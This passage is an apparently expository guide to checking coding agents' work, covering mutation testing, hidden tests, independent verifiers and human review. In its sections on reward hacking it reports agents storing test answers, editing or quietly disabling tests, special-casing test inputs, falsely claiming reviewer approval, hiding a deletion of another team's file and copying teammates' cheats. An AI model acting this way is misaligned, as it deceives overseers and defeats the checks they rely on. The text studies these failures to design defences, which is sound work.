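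Mutation testing is slow because the tests run again for each mutant. If the tests take ten minutes, running them on 120 mutants one after another takes 20 hours, so teams usually sample the mutants or mutate only the code that has just changed. A high score shows that the tests detect small changes to what the program does now, but the original program could still be wrong.

### Why coverage is the weaker measure

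Coverage is popular because it is easy to measure. Line coverage counts the lines that the tests run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes they reach at each decision, such as "yes" and "no" for `x > best`. The test on [2, 5, 3] alone runs every line of `largest` and takes both branches, so coverage is 100%, although the tests miss two of the three planted faults. Deleting the expected value from the test would leave coverage at 100% but make the test almost useless. To kill a mutant, a test has to run the faulty line and fail because the result is wrong.

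*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three coding agents to replace them. The agents could read and run the code. The last column gives the share of tests that still passed after the researchers replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing.

| Who wrote the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests that pass on stubs |
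|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| People | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

The agents beat the projects' own developers on both coverage and mutation score, but every group's mutation score was at least 10 points below its coverage. The agents' lead shrank as projects grew, and on projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as the developers. Part of the agents' advantage comes from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 per project, and each covered far fewer lines than a human-written test.

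Agents do much worse when they have to derive the tests from a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and no code. Each mutant broke a single requirement, and the reference tests killed all of them. The best agent's tests, from Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5% of the mutants, and those from GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%. Yet about 95% of these agents' tests were valid, meaning they passed on the correct program. The same agents were much better at building the applications than at testing them. The programs they built from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests.

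For example, one surviving mutant of a search command ignored every file after the first, although the specification required the command to accept several. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one file, so the mutant passed. Another mutant of the same program produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus 5's test for that feature checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classed 14.63% of the assertions in agent-written tests as weak, meaning that they checked only such things as whether a value exists or has the right type. The share was only slightly lower in tests written by people.

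The case for mutation score over coverage rests mainly on this logic, and evidence from real bugs favors it less clearly. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), 11 language models wrote 101,123 tests for Java methods with known bugs. When the models were given the corrected code, those whose tests had higher average scores also caught more of the real bugs. The correlation was 0.86 for both branch coverage and mutation score, where 1 would be perfect. Among sets of tests from the same model, both correlations were weak. Both scores are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for judging whether a particular set of tests will catch a bug.

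Neither coverage nor mutation score helps much if the code already contains the bug. Coverage then had almost no relation to whether the tests found it. Mutation testing does not apply, because it starts from tests that pass on the current code, which excludes those that expose the bug. Zhao and colleagues show a method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, but that returned "false" when Java stored them as different types. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the answer "false". Such a test runs the faulty line and kills mutants, but it fails when someone fixes the bug.

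### Checks on the running program

A runtime check tests a condition while the program is in use. Just before it returns, `largest` could check that its result is in the list and that no element exceeds it, and stop with an error otherwise. This covers the inputs the program receives in use, including those that no generator produced, but it requires going through the list again on every call. A pass shows only that the result was correct for that call. If the check fails, the agent gets an error message and, if the program records it, the input responsible.

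Agents can use logs and measurements to check behaviour that is hard to capture in a test of one function. In the OpenAI project, Codex can start a private copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, and search its logs and performance data. Lopopolo reports that this made requests such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms" practical, since the agent can measure the result itself. A private copy may still differ from the live system, so the same checks are worth running after release.

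### When the loop itself is broken

High coverage with many surviving mutants is the clearest sign that tests run the code without checking it. Agents often don't look for such signs. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests, and found no attempt to measure coverage in 55.7% of them. The agent ran its tests and repaired them until they passed, but passing tests show nothing about the code they leave out. In 11.1% of runs it kept a bad oracle. Some of these tests required behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, and others had checks that it had loosened until they no longer tested the intended property. Agents under pressure to pass can also exploit tests more deliberately. On 41 projects, a prompt that warned against the failures found in the Codex runs improved most measures.

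Unstable tests can pass and fail on the same code, and may depend on timing, the network or random inputs. Egashira and colleagues ran each set of tests three times on the correct program and discarded the tests whose results changed. The OpenAI team often just reruns an unstable test, and Lopopolo argues that this suits a project where corrections take little effort and waiting wastes a lot of time. Rerunning is riskier when the fault itself is intermittent. If two copies of a payment service charge a customer twice in half of all test runs, a rule that accepts the first pass in up to three attempts will miss the fault 87.5% of the time. When a test uses random inputs, saving the input that failed lets the agent repeat the failure and investigate it.

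Checks that never ran can be hard to spot because the final report may look normal. In the experiments by Sion and April, some verifiers wrote tests that take their inputs as arguments, but the program that ran the tests supplied none. Those tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version, and made up 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had initially counted as invalid. In one arrangement, these failures helped block correct programs in 14 of 15 cases. The number fell to 8 once the tests ran properly. The error was found because a builder refused to change its code and explained that the tests had been called without their arguments.

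The same mistake can make tests look better than they are. A test that fails on every program will seem to kill every mutant, so Egashira and colleagues discard tests that fail on the correct program before calculating the score. Missing checks can also raise a pass rate, as they did on the healthcare platform.

A loop should therefore record "did not run" separately from "passed" and "failed", and compare the number of tests that ran with the number expected. It also helps to run all the tests on two versions of `largest`, one known to be correct and one with its comparison reversed. If the tests reject the first or accept the second, the fault is in the tests or in the program that runs them.

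## How an agent can pass the checks without meeting the requirement

Even when every test runs properly, work can pass them all without meeting the requirement. Sion and April distinguish three causes, which need different remedies.

Sometimes an agent works only to pass the tests, so it stops at the first program that passes them, even if that program doesn't satisfy the specification. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent raises its score without doing the job.

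Code and tests can also be based on the same misreading of the requirement, even if the agent isn't trying to game the checks. For example, the builder took "retry" to mean a second request in the same login session.

Finally, the code may be right at release while the builder's tests cover only the behaviour the builder anticipated. A later change that breaks an untested behaviour will then pass the tests.

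### Working out the evaluation gap

For a single program, the evaluation gap is its pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the hidden ones.

Take the function `largest` again, with [2, 5, 3] and [4] as the visible tests. Suppose the hidden tests use ten other lists. Seven contain only positive numbers, and three contain several different numbers, all negative. Four programs would score as follows:

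| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 0 points |
| Starts `best` at 0 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 10 | 30 points |
| Reads "largest" as "furthest from zero" | 2 of 2 | 7 of 10 | 30 points |
| Stores the two visible answers and returns 0 for every other list | 2 of 2 | 0 of 10 | 100 points |

The average gap is 40 points. Sion and April count whole programs instead of individual tests, which gives a gap of 75 points. All four programs pass the visible tests, but only one passes every hidden test. Gaps from studies that count differently are therefore not comparable.

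The size of a gap doesn't show its cause. Here, a coding slip and a misreading each produce a gap of 30 points. If the person who wrote the hidden tests had also read "largest" as "furthest from zero", the program with the misreading would have no gap, and the correct program would fail three tests. A gap of zero also doesn't show whether the builder's own tests would catch a future fault.

### When the tests become the target

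*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing the checks and meeting the requirement on 30 large programming tasks, ranging in size from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test may use all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that satisfies it should pass both sets of tests.

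Agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gaps grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some small programs have features that interact heavily and some large ones divide into separate parts.

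In the most extreme example that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent asked to build a C compiler stored the answers to the visible tests instead. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program directing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, which was the one with the stored answers.

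Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked on their own failed when combined. Making features work together is harder than building them one by one. In one example, an agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since they also say the agent here was not gaming the tests on purpose.

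This difference affects which fixes will help. When the researchers added combination tests to the visible set, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9 because the agent could see what it was getting wrong. But the compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and the gap barely moved on several other tasks. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. The agents used models from early 2026 or before, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models had smaller gaps, so the exact figures have probably changed. Weaker models scored just as well on the visible tests, so a team that switched to a cheaper model might not notice that the work had got worse.

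An agent can also improve something it can measure by sacrificing something that no test checks. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data. The resulting database passed its tests but was useless. A test that writes a value, restarts the database and reads the value back would probably have caught this. Anyone who asks an agent to improve speed or cost should first list what the agent could sacrifice, and test those things as well.

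### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this doubt in *ImpossibleBench* by making tests contradict the specification. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, and in others they added a second test with a different expected answer for the same input. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

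The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported to open-source projects. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also changed how the program compares values, or returned special answers when they recognised a test.

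These rates come from 2025 models in a situation where honest work could not succeed. They show what an agent may do when it is stuck, but not how often agents cheat on tasks they can complete.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, comes closer to ordinary work. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

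| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the difference between them and the worst is far too large to be chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and also sells private tests to AI developers.

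*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. Constantin reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Records of what the agent did are better evidence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to search them for cheating, but warns that its own search may have missed cases.

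### Keeping the tests out of the builder's reach

The easiest precaution is to let the agent that writes the program read and run the tests but not change them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It doesn't stop an agent from writing a program that gives special answers to the inputs in the tests.

Hiding the tests prevents that as well. It cut cheating on the impossible tasks almost to zero, though this partly follows from the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. It also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they lost useful feedback. A sensible compromise is to give the agent visible tests that it can't edit and use hidden tests to decide whether to accept its work.

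Someone has to write the hidden tests, keep them secret, and make sure they check only what the specification requires. In a pilot on 20 short exercises, Sion and April found only one gap. It came from a hidden test with a negative input that the specification did not cover, so the builder was not at fault.

If the builder's program fails a hidden test, the builder needs enough information to repair it. Sion and April's verifier returns a counterexample containing the input, what the program did and the rule it broke. For the payment service, that might be "Paying with key K, losing the reply, logging in again and resending created two transactions, but the specification allows one." The builder does not receive the test code or a suggested fix. After the repair, the verifier runs all its tests again, so a patch for only that sequence is unlikely to pass. Each counterexample still reveals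 one hidden case, which is a good reason to limit the number of rounds, and Sion and April allowed three.

Instructions help too, but less reliably. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which included instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task and ask for a person lowered it further, to 9%. The same option cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also reduced performance on the solvable tasks by a fairly small amount. Letting agents resubmit after a failure increased cheating from 33% to 38% across models, while honest success rose from 80% to 83%.

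Teams of agents add a further problem, because agents can copy each other's cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record. Anyone who finds a cheat should therefore remove it from the shared record as well as reject it, and start later tasks with agents that have not seen it. Telling agents that passing the visible tests is enough also seems unwise, since 33% cheated without seeing an example.

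### Shared misreadings and untested behaviour

Hiding the tests does not help if their author misreads the specification in the same way as the builder. The remedy is to have someone else derive tests from the specification without seeing the builder's code, notes or tests. Sion and April warn that a second agent that reads any of these can pick up the builder's interpretation. Two agents that run the same model may also tend to misread the specification in the same way, even in separate conversations.

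Independent tests take computing time and cause some false alarms. In Sion and April's experiments, a separate verifier used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per task on top of the builder's own work. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong about what the program should do. Most of these required behaviour that the specification did not settle, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system could not encode. Even a low error rate can block a lot of good work if one failed test is enough to stop a release. If each of 60 tests independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. A person therefore needs to see which tests the builder disputes and why, and decide the cases that the specification leaves open.

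Of the three causes, Sion and April observed only untested behaviour. In their main study, the builder's final programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so there was no evaluation gap. The builder had correctly tied payment keys to the user, but its tests never checked this. When the researchers planted faults that tied payment keys, or the markers for moving through pages of results, to a login session, the builder's tests missed them all ten times. Across all the planted faults, a separate verifier caught more than the builder's tests did.

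Hidden tests of the finished program cannot reveal this weakness, because the program is correct. Mutation testing can reveal it, but is slow. The missing tests then have to become part of the project so that they run after every later change. The study covered three small services with precise specifications and a strong builder. Sion and April suggest that these conditions may have kept the other two causes from appearing.

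### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Code can pass good tests that the agent never saw and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The pull requests addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for fairness. The benchmark normally hides its tests from the agent, so these passes did not come from the most obvious forms of cheating. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

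Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' changes was still about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

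Some of the rejected changes either failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, failures that better tests might have caught. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and the benchmark's tests were not designed to check for either problem. If the person delegating the work wants code that colleagues can maintain, that is part of the requirement, and someone or something has to read the code to check it.

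The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the complaints about quality. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the study's benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was no longer a good measure of leading models, because its tests had flaws and because of contamination, which can occur when a model has already seen the problems or their solutions during training. A team that reuses the same hidden tests for years may have the same problems, particularly if the tests are in a public repository.

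## Review by a second agent and by people

A reviewer can object to things that no test checks, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. But a reviewer who starts with the builder's code and explanation may adopt the builder's view of the task. Sion and April therefore control what a reviewing agent sees, and in what order.

### Specification first, code second

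Their verifier starts in a fresh context, meaning that its input contains nothing from the builder's conversation. It then works in two phases:

1. **Specification phase.** The verifier gets the specification, the approved Verification Contract and the list of functions it can call, but not the code. It writes tests for each claim and lists the points that the specification leaves open. Nobody can change these tests afterwards.
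2. **Code phase.** The verifier can now read the code but not edit it. It adds tests for boundaries and error handling that it can see only in the code, and for mutants that survived the tests so far.

For the payment service, the specification phase might produce a test that retries a payment from a new login session, because the specification ties each key to a user. In the code phase, the verifier might notice that the program stores just the first 64 characters of a key. It could then test two keys that differ only in the 65th character, which the specification alone would have given it no reason to try.

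The verifier sends any failure to the builder as a counterexample and does not repair the code itself. If it did, it would become a second builder whose work nobody had checked. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, gives another reason to keep the roles apart. Mahon had several models repeatedly and blindly look for bugs and fix them. The models reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. Many runs ended with the model adding and removing the same changes in a cycle. A counterexample guards against unneeded repairs because the builder can run it to see whether the failure is real.

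A verifier needs more than a separate conversation to be independent of the builder. Sion and April adapt a standard for critical software that also covers who manages the checkers and who pays them. For agents, this means that the builder's loop must not start, configure or stop the verifier, and that the verifier's score must not depend on whether the builder passes.

### Forty-six planted faults

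Sion and April tested the procedure on three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the documents and payments service themselves. To avoid relying only on their own design, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service. The services contained 46 planted faults in total, each a single small edit that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Sion and April registered their settings and two main hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

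Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the program and wrote tests for it in each of five runs per service. Verifiers then wrote their own tests, and the researchers counted the planted faults that each set caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Verifier with the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
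| Verifier with specification and code from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Two-phase verifier | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Two-phase verifier from another provider (GPT-5.5) | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

All the verifiers except GPT-5.5 ran the same model as the builder. The two-phase verifier missed about a third as many faults as the builder's own tests (4.6% against 14.9%). It did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and tied on the other 34. If the 12 differences were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time (2 × (1 + 12)/2^12).

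The extra faults the two-phase verifier caught mostly involved interactions that the builder had never tested. In ten chances to catch a payment key or page marker tied to a login session, the builder's tests caught none and the verifier caught six. That miss rate is still high for a fault that can charge a customer twice.

It is less clear that the order of the phases matters for catching faults. Over five runs, the two-phase verifier caught the fault in 220 of 230 cases. Tests from both phases caught it in 186 cases, only the specification-phase tests in 27, and only the code-phase tests in 7. However, the code phase came second and built on tests that already existed. A verifier that had the code from the start caught more faults than one that saw only the specification. The builder's code was correct in every run, so reading it could not mislead the verifiers, whereas Konstantinou and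 colleagues found that faulty code can be misleading.

The specification phase had a clearer advantage in finding ambiguities. It produced at least one open question in 91.1% of the runs that included it. In the documents and payments service, the two-phase Claude verifier asked about the empty payment key in all five runs, and in three of them how to match upper and lower case outside the basic Latin alphabet. The builder, the verifier that had the code from the start, and GPT-5.5 raised neither question. No agent asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, so a person still has to look for omissions.

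### The cost of false alarms

Independent tests sometimes reject good work. Even after the researchers corrected the error in how they ran the tests, the two-phase verifier would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Yet only 0.7% of its tests were wrong, compared with 0.6% of the builder's. GPT-5.5 would have blocked no correct programs, but it also caught fewer faults.

When the researchers discarded every test that failed on their reference program, the number of blocked programs fell to 2. A working team has no reference program to identify bad tests, so 8 in 15 is the better guide to what to expect. No final program in the study became wrong because of a bad test.

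The evidence also has a large gap because every program that reached the point of release was correct. Sion and April could therefore measure how often the verifier blocks good work but not how often it stops bad work. The tests caught only faults that Sion and April had planted, and agents may make other kinds of mistakes. The verifier also showed no advantage on one of the three small services.

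The poor result for a verifier from another provider comes from a single pair of models. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens per run and the two-phase Claude verifier about 126,000, so GPT-5.5 may have missed more faults because it did less work. So far, direct evidence supports using a fresh context but not a different provider.

### Reviewers that run the work

A reviewer that only reads code has to predict what the code will do. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, the website for Jing and colleagues' PBT-Bench, describes the benchmark's planted bugs as able to survive a ten-minute code review. But the best agent found most of them by running tests.

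*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied critics, which are reviewing agents that run the work. A critic starts in a fresh context with the task and access to the builder's workspace. It runs its own checks and returns its findings, but it may not edit the work, so the builder makes the repairs. The study compared four versions of this arrangement with 13 ways of getting the builder to check itself. It used seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

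| Arrangement | Change in tasks solved, Terminal-Bench | Change in tasks solved, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 points |
| Reminders to check during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The builder rechecks before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

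The ranges cover the average results of the different versions. The critics added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench. These increases were low partly because the critics ran on a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus. The best self-checks, which rejected the builder's first attempt to finish, improved SWE-bench scores almost as much as the critics did but added around 50% to the cost. Results for individual models varied widely, and one critic design lowered GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench by 3.4 points. The ranking of the four critic designs is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

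A critic can catch errors that the builder's own tests miss. In one task, a builder rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the builder's tests. The critic then tried a calculation that went below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original program's unsigned field leaves out, so the record no longer had the required format. The builder reproduced the failure, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests. Review also needs to happen early enough to leave time for repairs. On another task, the critic correctly found that a program did not clean up after a cancelled job, but the 45-minute limit expired before the builder had fixed it.

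Running the work can also damage it, so a reviewer should run its checks on a disposable copy. One builder told to test its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed part of the deployment set-up, and the builder failed a task that the same model passed without the instructions to test.

Every critic in the study could run code, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from running it. The closest comparison, between two self-checks, is largely inconclusive. Builders that had to inspect their changes gained 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 on SWE-bench, while builders that had to run the program gained 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and lost 0.5 on SWE-bench. The evidence is stronger for visual work. On 18 tasks such as games and interactive charts, human raters preferred the reviewed version more strongly when the critic had to look at the finished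 display. Their net preference over unreviewed work rose from 21.2 to 23.8 points for critics that saw only the task and the changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 points for critics that also saw the record of the builder's actions.

That record made the critics 29% to 43% more expensive. Results with it were better on Terminal-Bench, worse on the visual tasks and not clearly different on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving a critic only the task and the changes, which fits Sion and April's rule that a verifier should not see the builder's reasoning.

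Some teams already work like this. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes a short script at the database company Materialize that starts a fresh agent session to look for bugs in every pull request that becomes ready for review.

Reviewing agents are perhaps most useful for logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule but keeps running normally. A payment service that charges twice does not crash, so a fuzzer will not detect the error. Often nobody has written the rule down, so no test covers it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. A team can reasonably start with one plain request to a fresh agent and add specialised reviewers only if they find bugs the first one missed.

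### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding reviewers helps less than their individual success rates suggest. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In practice, some faults are harder than others for everyone. Say that 80% of faults are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while 20% are hard, and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall:

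0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20

But the share that both miss is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.13

The second reviewer lowers the share of missed faults from 20% to 13%, and a third lowers it to about 10%. If the reviewers missed faults independently, the shares would be 4% and 0.8%. Reviewers who have never spoken to each other can still miss the same faults if they find the same things difficult.

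This is correlated failure, which Knight and Leveson found in separately developed programs. The correlation is probably stronger when one reviewer reads another's comments. If two reviewers miss exactly the same faults, the second finds no additional faults.

One of the 15 faults in the equipment-loan service escaped the builder's tests and all four kinds of verifier in every run, a total of 25 attempts by models from two providers. The service's hidden tests did catch it. Someone who saw five sets of independent tests pass would have felt safe despite the fault.

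Extra critics also brought smaller gains in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On Terminal-Bench, one critic raised the share of tasks solved from 56.8% to 62.7%, turning a net 14% of the failures into successes. Four critics working at once raised it to 65.8%, but it would have reached 76% if each extra critic had turned the same proportion of the remaining failures into successes. Shared blind spots are only part of the explanation, since a builder cannot repair everything a critic finds. A second round of review by a single critic, after the builder's repairs, brought the share to 65.6%, almost the same as with four critics.

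It is still unclear whether using a reviewer from a different model family helps. In the same study, a Qwen model reviewed every builder's work. The two Qwen builders gained the most from review on Terminal-Bench but less than average on SWE-bench, so sharing a model family with the reviewer had no consistent effect. Giving reviewers different evidence is probably a safer way to make their mistakes differ. One reviewer can work from the specification alone and another from surviving mutants, while a person who knows the customers tries the feature.

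### What people catch, and how volume affects it

People know things about a product that nobody has told an agent. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The developers described AI-written changes that pass their tests and fix the reported problem but cause harm elsewhere that only someone who knows that part of the product would see. One such change, which the team noticed only after merging it, would have altered how nearly everyone views their mail.

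Even in the short banking program from the InfoQ experiment, human reviewers found only about half the faults. Large changes and long queues make the job harder, according to the survey:

| Problem | Reviewers who meet it at least half the time | More often since AI tools arrived | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
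| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Among respondents, 56% also found it harder than before to keep up with the number of reviews, while 22% found it easier. These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part. Newman and colleagues did not count missed bugs, so their survey supports the claim that review becomes shallower as changes grow but does not measure how much shallower.

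Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that Meta found the number of lines per change rose by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%. Together, these increases mean about 3.1 times as much code per developer. If reviewers spent no more time than before, each line would get about a third of the attention. Some of the extra code at Meta seems to be waiting longer for review, since the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Approval also slowed at the firms that Woodruff describes. Firms that insist on quick approval can't absorb the extra code by letting reviews take longer.

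In the survey, people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with their review queue than people who did not, probably because those with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. Most respondents (78%) thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. But 54% saw AI comments miss important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried as often that they had relied on AI too much to review properly themselves. That worry is reasonable, because someone who starts from an agent's list of problems may look only where the agent looked and miss the same issues. Reviewers can keep their reviews more independent, with little extra effort, by reading the request and forming a view before they open the agent's comments.

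### What to read instead of every line

In the survey, 71% of respondents said their attention when reviewing had shifted towards design and purpose, and 56% said they spent more effort checking whether a change addresses the right problem. Agents often write more code than they need to. Wang and colleagues found that agents' fixes for SWE-bench problems were consistently longer than the reference fixes, and they argue for giving people evidence that is easier to understand, such as previews and interactive summaries.

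*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. The effort of reviewing an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason rooted in the project, some checking beyond the routine automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code once it was merged. Respondents did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them. Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues had similar preferences. Apart from AI review, the measures they most often named as helpful were authors reviewing their own changes before submitting them and an explanation of what the change is for. Neither survey tested whether any of this leads reviewers to find more faults.

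For a change to the payment service, a reviewer with half an hour could read in this order:

1. The request, the approved claims and the list of changed files, to see whether the change solves the right problem and stays within its scope.
2. The open questions, and any tests that the builder disputes. Only a person can settle what the specification leaves open.
3. The counterexamples found so far and the list of what nobody has tested, such as retries that reach two copies of the service.
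4. Every edit to existing tests, and the lines that look up a key, record a transaction or check who the user is. These deserve a full reading because a small mistake there costs the most.

Like the Verification Contract, the first three items stay readable when the code grows long. But reading less code has drawbacks. Several developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed did not want to automate review fully, because reviewing is how they keep track of what is happening in the product. Test reports also don't show wordy code or ignored conventions, which METR's maintainers often objected to.

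A team can limit both losses by picking some merged changes at random and having someone who knows the system read them in full. The arithmetic for random tests applies here too. If reviewers find no serious fault in 50 of these changes, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of all its merged changes contain a serious fault that a full reading would have caught.

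## Proving that a program meets its specification

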